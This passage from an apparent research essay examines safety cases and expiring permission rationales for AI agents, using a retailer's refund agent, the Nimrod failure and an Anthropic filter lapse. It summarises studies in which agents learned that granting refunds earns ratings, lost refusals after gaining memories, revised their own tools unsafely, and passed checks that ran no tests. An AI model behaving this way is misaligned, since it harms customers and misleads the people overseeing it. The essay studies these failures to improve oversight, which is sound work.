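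Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The first level of the argument divides the claim that the pump is safe into claims about three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The author would have to challenge this step before collecting evidence about any of them, for instance by asking whether the list is complete. If the retailer had worked this way, it would probably have noticed the weak step from test cases to live requests before anyone approved the £200 limit. The method seems sensible, but Hawkins illustrates it only with a simple example, and someone who wants a particular answer may choose objections that are easy to refute.

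### Arguments that look better than they are

Reviewers also need to recognise fallacies, errors in reasoning that can make a weak argument seem strong. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues published a classification of the fallacies in safety arguments. The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway is an example, because people took the absence of a disaster as proof that one would not happen.

Kelly describes a less obvious error in his 2008 article, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises. An author draws a goal such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log, the list in which engineers record each hazard and what they have done about it. The goal looks complete even though there may be many exceptions to it. Because it covers only "identified" hazards, it could also be true even if the engineers had overlooked the most dangerous one. Even this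 limited claim would have been false for the Nimrod, because 40% of its hazards were still open.

Diagrams can make such errors harder to notice. Kelly warns that large, colourful diagrams give authors and readers too much confidence, and Haddon-Cave recalls GSN drawings yards long. The NASA study of confidence calculations found that scores can have the same effect. Kelly also describes the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that part of the system does not quite work but argues that something else makes this acceptable. Each excuse may be reasonable, so a reviewer needs to ask how many there are and whether anyone considered fixing the system instead.

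### Whether safety cases work

Safety cases have been used for several decades, but there is little evidence about whether they make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reviewed the research in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and described the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. All three work at the University of York, where GSN began, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

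The main study they found, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. That literature contained very little systematic testing. Habli and colleagues consider reports of successful projects to be little more than detailed anecdotes. An earlier review for the British government, which Wilkinson quotes, found "good support" for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review dealt with perceived benefits, and it found mixed opinions about safety culture and cost.

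Better evidence is lacking for practical reasons. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. The accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are also extremely rare. Most other safety activities have the same problem, so Habli and colleagues argue that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and when.

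A proposed study, which nobody has carried out, would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a GSN argument, a detailed hazard log and the usual paperwork for the DO-178C guidelines. Researchers would first test how well engineers understood the software's hazards under each method, then count safety events over five years. One plausible hypothesis is that a clearer argument would make little difference for familiar software that controls wheel brakes, but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If that is right, AI agents are a promising use for safety arguments, because firms have little experience with agents.

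The lack of evidence undermines the claim that AI companies should adopt safety cases because they have been proven to work in nuclear power and aviation, though it does not imply that they are useless. Their use in those industries is much better established than their effect. Habli and colleagues also note that the money for a safety case is likely to come from other safety work. The retailer should choose 100 attempts to cheat its agent over an elaborate GSN diagram if it can afford only one of the two.

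Firms with AI agents may be able to produce better evidence than the aviation industry can on whether safety cases work. Improper refunds are far more common than air crashes, and a large firm might have dozens of similar agents. It could require a written safety argument for half of them, chosen at random, and compare losses after six months. The firm would need to recognise improper refunds reliably, and the teams might copy each other's ideas. Even so, this would be a more direct test than anything Habli and colleagues found.

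### Objections to safety cases for advanced AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who also work at York, support safety cases for advanced AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the practice. Researchers often justify the approach by pointing to its use in other hazardous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

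The main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. Most concern the decision to release a finished model and rely on tests having found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers test their products too, but they also base their safety arguments on the decisions engineers made throughout development. An equivalent argument for AI would cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the safeguards at release, and monitoring until the model is withdrawn.

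This objection is fair for much of the research but less so for some recent practice. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage, for example, began with its training methods. Also, Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on release decisions, and said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

Feakins and colleagues also question the choice of hazards. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is hazardous long before it causes one, and it is unclear who should decide when the hazard is serious enough to include. The same difficulty arises with permissions. The retailer's argument covers only the money the retailer loses to improper refunds, so it leaves out honest customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

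Another complaint is that some safety cases do not explain how their evidence supports their claims. One published example cites evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without any argument connecting the two. GSN allows this for simple claims, such as one about the contents of a test report. But a claim of no risk is not simple, and readers need to know how the evidence is supposed to rule out attacks that nobody has tested.

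Feakins and colleagues diagrammed the kind of argument they would prefer, using two dangers: models that deceive their developers, and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the argument covers development, release and the period afterwards. The diagram makes it easier to see which stages a developer has neglected. But they took the evidence from existing research and did not apply the argument to a particular model, so it illustrates their approach without testing it.

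According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm the way people think about risk, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to paper safety.

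The reply is only partly convincing because it describes what a good safety case does, and the worry is about safety cases written by companies that want to release their models. Such a company has a strong incentive to stop collecting evidence once it has enough to argue that its model is safe. Hawkins's method addresses this incentive more directly by requiring the author to look for contrary evidence at every level. A company could also take Greenblatt's advice and publish its evidence without an argument, but its staff would still have to decide whether to release the model, and outsiders would not know how they decided.

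### Filters that did not run

Anthropic found in 2026 that its operations did not match its documents. In May 2025, it first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report.

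The cause was a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic therefore had no ordinary record that could have alerted a reviewer. Outside vendors had recruited the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a weapon.

Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and most of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though it depends on the model having marked the right conversations.

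Anthropic's first risk report came out in February, while the filters were still off. Anthropic now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has revised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Because of the discovery, it also thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely.

The resemblance to the Nimrod is limited. Nobody appears to have come to harm, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. The February report left out the platforms, whereas the Nimrod safety case described a fire suppression system that did not exist. But in both cases a safeguard was missing from part of the system, and someone had to check whether it worked everywhere it was needed, because reading the safety documents more carefully would not have revealed the gap.

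An outside reviewer could have found every step of an argument about the filters convincing without knowing that the feedback platforms existed. A log of blocked requests would not have helped, because the setting had turned off logging for the same traffic. The reviewer would have needed a complete list of the routes people could use to reach the models, preferably from the engineers who maintained them, and would then have needed to send a forbidden request through each route.

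### Safety arguments written by language models

Writing a safety case takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. Each case covered one of seven requirements in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. The agent searched the manufacturer's design documents, test reports and other records, refined its searches, and wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

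Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 49 had no link to a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues plausibly see the missing links as useful signs of gaps in the manufacturer's documentation, but the agent could also have overlooked a document or made up the evidence. The other 307 items are harder to judge, because the researchers counted the links without checking whether the evidence was correct.

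They also trained a second model to decide whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an independent auditor's records, but the test included at most 30 pairs of statements. The test did not use the 70 assurance cases, so it does not show how many of them were sound. The agent used a fairly small model that the manufacturer could run on its own computers to keep its documents private. A stronger model might leave fewer gaps.

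Ikhwantri and colleagues report a worse problem in most earlier systems, which relied on what a language model had learned in training instead of the product's own documents. These systems produced well-formed arguments that were unsound or factually wrong. Such a model could easily repeat the worst error in the Nimrod safety case by writing that an aircraft has fire suppression in a certain kind of bay because most aircraft do.

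Automating safety cases, even accurately, could remove one of the main benefits of writing them. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their systems better, which might not happen if software wrote them. The retailer's manager would learn very little from approving a rationale a model produced in ten seconds. If rationales took almost no effort to produce, a firm could also have one for every permission without anyone having thought about any of them.

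Language models may be more useful for finding objections, and some researchers have begun using them this way. Anthropic tried something similar with its August risk report. It gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that the model produced a review in 24 minutes, which found the section it examined largely faithful but made three criticisms. According to the review, one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was important and could have been published in some form.

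Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but released the report without fully addressing them. This is only one example, and a Claude model was reviewing its own developer's assessment of Claude models. But people can check an objection against the records without having to trust the model that raised it. A reassuring argument from a model is much harder to check, because the reviewer has to look for what the model left out.

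### The same failures in a permission rationale

A permission rationale is unlikely to share some of the Nimrod safety case's problems, namely excessive length, high cost and consultants who have never seen the system. The retailer's record takes two minutes to read and an afternoon to write, and its author works for the firm.

The safety case would be much more vulnerable to the belief that the agent is safe anyway. Suppose nobody had objected to the £200 limit in March, and the grant came up for renewal in July. The agent would have handled about 60,000 requests without a reported problem, and the head of customer operations would probably have treated renewal as a formality. But the finance team cannot reliably recognise improper refunds, so the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that the agent was safe. The owner should have to explain how the firm would have found out if the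 agent had been losing money.

The retailer could also describe a safeguard that does not cover every way of issuing a refund. Its decision record says that software in front of the payment service holds refunds above £200 for staff. The software may do this for refunds made through the website but not for those made from an account that developers use for testing. Reading the software's design would not be enough to rule this out. Someone should try to issue a £250 refund by every available route and check the payment company's statement to see whether any money moved.

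The staff who used to handle refund claims know the most about false ones. They could probably have told the testers in an hour which stories dishonest customers tell and which are hardest to disprove. Neither the decision record nor the GSN diagram has a place for their views. The retailer could fix this by asking two of them to read the draft and add their objections before the owner signs it.

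A signature can also hide unfinished work. Two claims in the retailer's argument are still undeveloped: that live requests are no harder to judge than the test cases, and that the finance team will notice excessive losses. They are like the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case. The owner may have good reasons to go ahead with a low limit while staff investigate them, but the claims should appear beside the signature so that anyone who approves the grant knows what is missing.

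Confirmation bias may be harder to control at the retailer than in the offshore industry. No regulator is likely to read the argument for a £200 refund limit, and the person who writes it wants the agent to work. The finance director is the best available substitute for a regulator, because improper refunds count against the firm's results. This helps only if they read the test report as well as the summary and are willing to lower the limit when the answers are poor.

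## Why the reasons for a permission go out of date

The head of customer operations signed the retailer's decision record on 20 January 2026. By July, the agent, its customers and the retailer's finances may all have changed, while the record stays the same. Four kinds of change can make the reasons in the record out of date.

- **The model.** The retailer may switch to a new model, or its supplier may retrain the old one and keep the name. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that suppliers do not always announce such updates, though it has no data on how often this happens.
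- **Everything else that shapes the agent.** Staff may edit its instructions or connect a new tool. Some agents also store memories and write reusable skills for themselves, a form of *continual learning*.
- **The setting.** Thieves may share a lie that works, or the retailer may start to sell phones, which attract more fraud than coats.
- **The principal's tolerance.** After a bad quarter, the finance director may cut the tolerance for improper refunds from £2,500 a month to £1,000.

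The reasons for a permission can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. If the markets become chaotic, the agent still has the same model, strategy and credentials, but the tests no longer justify letting it trade alone.

### Valid evidence that no longer applies

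The same paper distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and sound, for example because the testers ran the test properly. It is applicable if the conditions under which people gathered it still match the system and setting for which they now use it. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(e, t) AND Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time.

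Suppose the retailer changes models in March. The January test report is still valid evidence of how the old agent handled 3,000 cases, but it no longer applies because a different agent is now issuing the refunds. The new agent may be safer, but the retailer doesn't know. The lies that staff missed when they settled the test cases are a different problem, because they made the report partly invalid from the start.

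If the retailer cuts the loss it will tolerate to £1,000 a month, the evidence is still valid and applicable but too weak. The new limit allows five improper refunds of £200 a month, and the 3,000 clean tests only rule out an average of more than about ten a month.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this loss of applicability *evidence decay* and notes that it can happen without the system failing a test. For example, the courier's tracking service might start reporting parcels left with a neighbour as "not delivered". The agent would then refund customers who have their parcels, but it would still pass all the January tests because they use the old tracking data.

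The expiry date in the decision record only partly protects against this. A date suits evidence that weakens steadily, but *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about AI systems often loses its value in sudden jumps. The retailer's tests could become inapplicable on 21 January, six months before the expiry date.

### Whether a changed agent is still the authorised one

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by its history, so under their definition the retailer could replace its agent's model and still have the same agent. The agent consists of an identity record, a private memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, while the model and the computer it runs on are replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved one agent to a new host and from Codex to Claude, and it kept its identity, its memory and its record of past tasks. Such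 a move needs authorisation, and the old copy has to stop acting so that two copies do not both claim the same authority.

This definition helps settle which copy may act and who is responsible for it. It is less useful for setting a refund limit, because the agent could remain "the same" while its new model approves refunds the old one would have refused. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their results do not show that the agent behaves as it did before. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes five measures of an agent's identity, including consistency and persistence, but a consistent agent can still be wrong about who deserves a refund.

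The better test for a permission is whether every claim that justified granting it still has applicable evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* similarly does not presume that authority survives a relevant change just because the agent's identity does. Under this test, a changed agent can keep some permissions but not others. After a change of model, for example, the refund agent could still look up orders while its permission to issue refunds of up to £200 is on hold until it has been retested.

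### Small changes that add up

The test is easy to apply to a new model but harder with a long series of small edits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's compliance with safety rules falls by 1% with each version. Each drop is too small to set off an alarm, but after 50 versions compliance has fallen by about 40%.

Suppose the refund agent starts out making two improper refunds a month, and each update to its instructions raises that number by 10%. The first update would raise the expected number of failures in 3,000 tests from 0.60 to 0.66, a difference no reviewer could detect. After 20 updates, the agent makes more than 13 improper refunds a month. At £200 each, these would exceed the £2,500 tolerance, even though every reviewer who compared the new version with the previous one could honestly have reported no noticeable difference.

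A fixed standard would catch this. If the retailer required every version to complete the 3,000 tests without an improper refund, the twentieth update would have only about a 2% chance of passing.

In the US, manufacturers can get many medical devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can then make minor changes without a new application. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells them to compare each changed device with the version the agency last cleared, rather than with the version just before the change. If the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply again, even if no single change would have required it.

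However, each newly cleared device can become the baseline for the next, so devices can still drift a long way from anything anyone tested thoroughly. Critics call this *predicate creep*, after the "predicate" device used for comparison. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for the origin of tumours that the FDA cleared in 2008 because it was similar to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders. The agency had cleared that software because it was similar to a kit for detecting illegal drugs, and all three compared samples with a database.

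Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot and found 50 devices across 15 FDA product categories. This is evidence of drift, but it doesn't show that the robot is dangerous, since categories are only a rough guide to how much a technology has changed. The Nimrod aircraft's fire risk also built up gradually, through three modifications over about 20 years.

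The retailer would make the same mistake if it treated every approved version as the new standard. It should keep the original claim, at most one improper refund in 800 requests, and test each version against it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes software that does something similar for agents that rewrite their own rules. The software replays all the earlier test cases under the current rules and reports a failure if any case gets worse by a set amount, even if others improve. It can only detect problems that the old cases cover, so it would miss a new kind of lie.

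### How agents changed after deployment

Several recent experiments have measured how an agent's behaviour shifts as it learns. One, in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent with a memory, and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds earn high ratings.

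This was a single simulation with ten test questions and an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that the timing of a test can matter as much as its quality, since a firm that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Shao and colleagues also let a programming agent save strategies from ordinary coding tasks, then asked it to write harmful software. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any memories and 54.4% afterwards, although nobody had altered the model. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. By contrast, when models retrained themselves on data they had generated, their safety declined gradually.

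To find the cause, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents memories of harmless tasks only. All seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the rate on one web-browsing benchmark rose from 37% to 51%. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible. Most of the memories described how to get a task done, and agents that relied on them became more likely to act. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but made agents refuse harmless ones too. A refund agent that did this would turn away honest customers.

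*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures. The researchers let personal assistants revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools during everyday tasks, then froze the assistants and tested them. The revised assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unrevised copies failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that the unrevised copies would pass and the revised ones would fail, which largely explains the zero. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the revised assistants failed 32% and the unrevised ones 24%. This comparison is fairer, though the search probably still exaggerates the difference.

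The revised assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so a firm that measured only completed tasks would have concluded its agent was improving. One assistant had written itself a tool that removed private details only on request, though removing them by default would have been safer. Das and colleagues found that tools and skills were the riskiest things for an agent to revise, with failures in 56% of tests.

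All three studies used artificial tasks, and each either tested agents with harmful requests or searched for failures. They show that learning can undermine earlier safety tests, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary business use.

### How far documents fall behind

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly safety rationales for AI agents go out of date, but good evidence exists for other software documents. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) checked the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub for references to code that no longer existed. They found at least one in 28.9% of the projects, and 82.3% had contained one at some point. These references typically stayed for years before anyone fixed them.

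Many software projects now have a *context file*, which describes the project to programming agents at the start of each session. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 statements in such files about where folders and files are, and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When developers moved code, they corrected 61% of the statements this made outdated, usually in the same change.

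Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of the software may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. They conclude that the rules often describe the design a team wants instead of the one it has. A permission rationale is probably more like these rules than like a list of folders, because it describes how people believe a system behaves, and no error message appears when they are wrong.

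Agents are unlikely to correct such documents. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents with real instructions that had become outdated, including a test command that pointed to a folder its developers had moved. Agents followed the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with one model, the first check of the agent's work ran no tests, although the computer reported success. None of the agents repaired the instructions. They still finished the task nearly every time, so a maintainer who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

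The retailer cannot count on its supplier's documents either. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, models usually have a *model card* that describes them. An adapted model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that major releases were more likely than minor ones to change the model itself, but no more likely to change its card. A firm that relied on the card to decide whether to retest could therefore miss a major change.

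### The refund agent with a new model and a memory

Suppose nobody has challenged the £200 limit, and in May the retailer moves the agent to a newer version of its model and lets it remember earlier conversations so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. The table shows how these changes affect the main parts of the retailer's argument.

| Part of the argument | State in May | Reason |
|---|---|---|
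| C2, C3: the £2,500 tolerance and the meaning of "improper" | Survive | The retailer sets these, and it has not changed its mind. |
| C4: "the agent" is the version of 20 January | Fails | That version no longer runs, and the definition does not mention memory. |
| G2: no request leads to more than £200 without approval | Survives | Separate software enforces the cap, and nobody has changed it. |
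| G3.1: no improper refund in 3,000 tests | Fails | The old model passed the tests. The new one has not taken them. |
| G3.2: live requests are no harder than the tests | Unknown | It never had any evidence. Customers can now also influence what the agent remembers. |
| G4: the agent cannot change its own limit | Unknown | The agent can now write to a memory store, which is missing from January's list of access rights. |
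| G5: the agent in use is the one the retailer tested | Fails | The model and the memory are both new. |
| G6: the finance team will notice excessive losses | Unknown | Nobody has tested this, before or after the changes. |

The retailer does not have to start again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some updates require only a local check, while others can invalidate several claims at once. G2 needs no work, and someone can settle G4 in an hour by reading the new access list, but G3.1 needs a full set of tests.

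The retailer compares the agent's model, instructions and tools with the tested version every night, so the new model should set off an alarm on its first day. The memory might not, because the comparison doesn't include it. The decision record's conditions for withdrawal also list only those three things. If the retailer had added only the memory, its checks could have continued to show no difference from the tested version.

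Repeating the 3,000 tests would also miss many of the memory's effects, because in those tests the agent met every customer for the first time. The retailer would need to test the agent with the kinds of memories it is likely to collect, including some from customers trying to influence it. It should also test how the agent handles outdated memories. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an online shop's agent that read that free shipping started at orders of 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent didn't see the change and said that an order of 60 did not qualify. If the retailer cut its refund limit to £50, its agent might similarly keep promising customers immediate refunds of £200, even though the software would hold the payments.

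### Four days in ten

Retesting takes time, and the agent may change again soon afterwards. Suppose that a relevant change goes live every 10 days and that retesting takes 6. For the first 6 days after each change, the permission rests on evidence about an earlier version. The share of time with current evidence is

(10 − 6) / 10 = 40%

or 4 days in 10. The agent would handle about 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests without current evidence.

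The retailer could reach 90% by cutting retesting to one day or by limiting changes to one every 60 days. If changes arrived at least every 6 days, each round of tests would be out of date by the time it finished, so the evidence would never be current.

The result is less bad if changes arrive at random. If they come every 10 days on average and each one restarts the tests, the share is e^(−6/10), or about 55%, because some changes come close together, which leaves longer gaps between others.

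However, the 6 days start only when someone notices the change. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes *invalidation latency* as one measure of whether accountability holds up as systems change. For the retailer, this could be the time taken to notice that a change has undermined the old tests. If noticing takes 3 days, the evidence is current on only 1 day in 10.

The calculation also assumes that changes go live before anyone tests them. When the retailer controls a change, such as a new model or a new set of instructions, it can keep the old version running until the tests are complete. This delays the change by six days but leaves no gap in the evidence. The retailer cannot do this with a supplier's unannounced update or a new type of fraud.

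Memory is an awkward case because the agent receives a request about every four minutes and could store something new each time. By the simple calculation, its evidence would never be current. The retailer could test new memories in batches before releasing them to the agent, or decide that only certain kinds of memory count as relevant changes. Deciding that the other kinds are not relevant is a safety claim, so it would need its own evidence.

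### The case that updates make agents safer

An update can also make the retailer's agent safer. Developers often update agents to correct known weaknesses, and a newer model may be better at recognising lies. The January tests could then understate the agent's safety, and a strict retesting rule would keep a worse agent in use for longer. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) argues that evaluators should count the useful updates that strict checks reject, as well as the harmful ones they let through. Refusing an update can also be unsafe because, as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) notes, it may leave an agent following a rule that no longer applies.

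This is a reasonable objection to treating every change as a setback, but its supporters would need to show three things to justify keeping a permission without new tests.

They would first need evidence of improvement in the behaviour that the permission depends on, not just in general ability. Das and colleagues' assistants became better at their tasks but worse at safety, and AISI's judgement about internet access failed because newer models were more capable.

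The new version must also have no serious new weakness. Suppose the old agent fell for 30 of 100 attempts to cheat it, and the new one falls for only 10. If 3 of those 10 are tricks that the old agent resisted, and one of them spreads online, the retailer could lose more than before, despite the lower failure rate.

Finally, the test results have to predict what happens after release. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* reports experiments in which the checks used to select an update agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

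Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer probably has to apply for a new clearance, just as it would if the change might make the device less safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) investigates a more permissive approach, in which developers restrict an update so that the new model is guaranteed to meet a stated specification. That could spare a firm some retesting, but someone first has to write the specification in mathematical terms, which is hard for a requirement such as not believing convincing liars.

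Comparing the two versions would be more practical for the retailer. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as paying, refusing or passing it to a person. When they differ, the new version may be right. If they disagree on 40 of the 3,000 test cases, staff can read those 40 in an afternoon and see which version was right. Staff would still need to try new ways of cheating the agent, because the old cases contain few of them.

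## Tying permissions to current evidence

A firm can tie a permission to its evidence simply by setting a date on which the permission expires. More ambitious methods use software to recalculate an agent's authority whenever the evidence changes. These methods react faster, but they depend more on what people thought to write down beforehand.

### Expiry dates and review triggers

The retailer's decision record expires on 20 July and has two triggers: monthly losses above the tolerance, and any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools.

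An expiry date works even if nobody notices that anything has changed. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day of a six-month grant, the agent will keep its authority on outdated evidence for an average of three months. A one-month grant cuts this to about two weeks, but the owner then has to renew it twelve times a year and may soon stop reading it. The retailer's grant ends unless the owner renews it. If the date only triggered a reminder, a busy owner could ignore it and the permission would continue.

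A trigger can take effect on the day of a change, but only if the change is on the list and somebody notices it. The retailer's list omits the memory that the agent gained in May. The list would be more reliable if the retailer went through the safety argument and asked which events would make the evidence for each claim inapplicable. For the claim about the rate of improper refunds, this would add changes to the agent's memory or the courier's tracking data, new kinds of goods, and reports that customers are sharing a lie.

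Changing a permission may not stop an action that someone has already approved. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, recounts an example from the security organisation OWASP. A purchasing agent gets approval for a purchase, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase still goes ahead on the earlier approval. OWASP recommends checking authority again before each action and issuing permissions for a single task and a limited time.

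### Changes approved in advance

Some changes are predictable enough for a firm to agree on them with its regulator beforehand. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such agreements for medical devices, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again for each one.

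FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts. The retailer could write a similar plan:

- **Description of modifications:** what will change. The retailer may move to newer versions of the same supplier's model and reword the agent's instructions.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. The retailer will keep the old version running until the new one has completed the 3,000 test cases without an improper refund and resisted a set of attempts to cheat it.
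- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks. The retailer expects the new version to judge photographs better, but it may fall for lies that the old one resisted.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must carry out the changes exactly as the plan describes. A deviation from the plan, or a change outside it, still requires a new submission. The manufacturer must therefore decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Under the retailer's plan, a new memory or a £300 limit would need a new decision.

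For changes the retailer makes itself, a plan like this probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all the remedies, because it leaves no gap in the evidence and requires little beyond the testing. It doesn't help with changes outside the retailer's control, such as a supplier's unannounced update.

The EU's AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. A change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

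The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but the AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company may have checked the planned changes. The Act's definition also covers only changes to the system. A lie that spreads among customers can undermine the evidence just as badly without modifying the refund agent. The Act deals with such developments through a separate duty to monitor systems after release.

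### Safety cases that change with the system

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that people or software revise while the system is running, using data from that system. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term in 2015.

An early approach, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), leaves blanks in the argument for software to fill in. In its example, the software controlling an underwater vehicle picks a new configuration, verifies that it meets three requirements, and inserts the result into the argument. This works because the requirements are precise enough for software to verify. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to link such checks to monitoring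 and to regenerating the argument after a change. A December 2024 proposal extended dynamic safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The templates from Lee and colleagues also link claims to live measurements.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has a practical device for making that link. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, while *leading* indicators pick up signs of trouble before it causes harm. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. The refund agent could have these:

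| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2: no request leads to more than £200 without approval | Orders above £200 on the payment statement with no matching approval | Any | Lagging |
| G3: at most one request in 800 leads to an improper refund | Improper refunds among 100 random requests that staff reinvestigate each week | Any | Lagging |
| G3.2: live requests are no harder to judge than the tests | New kinds of lie that staff or other retailers report | Any that the agent has not faced in tests | Leading |
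| G5: the agent in use is the one the retailer tested | Changed decisions on 50 fixed requests, sent every night | More than two | Leading |
| G6: the finance team will notice excessive losses | Planted false refunds that the team misses | More than one in ten | Leading |

Under UL 4600, crossing a threshold means that the claim is false. This suits G2, because one unapproved payment is enough to disprove it. It suits G3 less well, because a single improper refund among 100 requests may be bad luck. An agent that makes only two improper refunds a month would set off this alarm about once a year. One that makes 30 a month would run for about four weeks on average before setting it off, and could lose more than £5,000 in that time. Reinvestigating 300 requests a week would shorten the delay to less than two weeks, but would cause about three false alarms a year.

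Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, adjust confidence in a claim instead of declaring it true or false. They divide an opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

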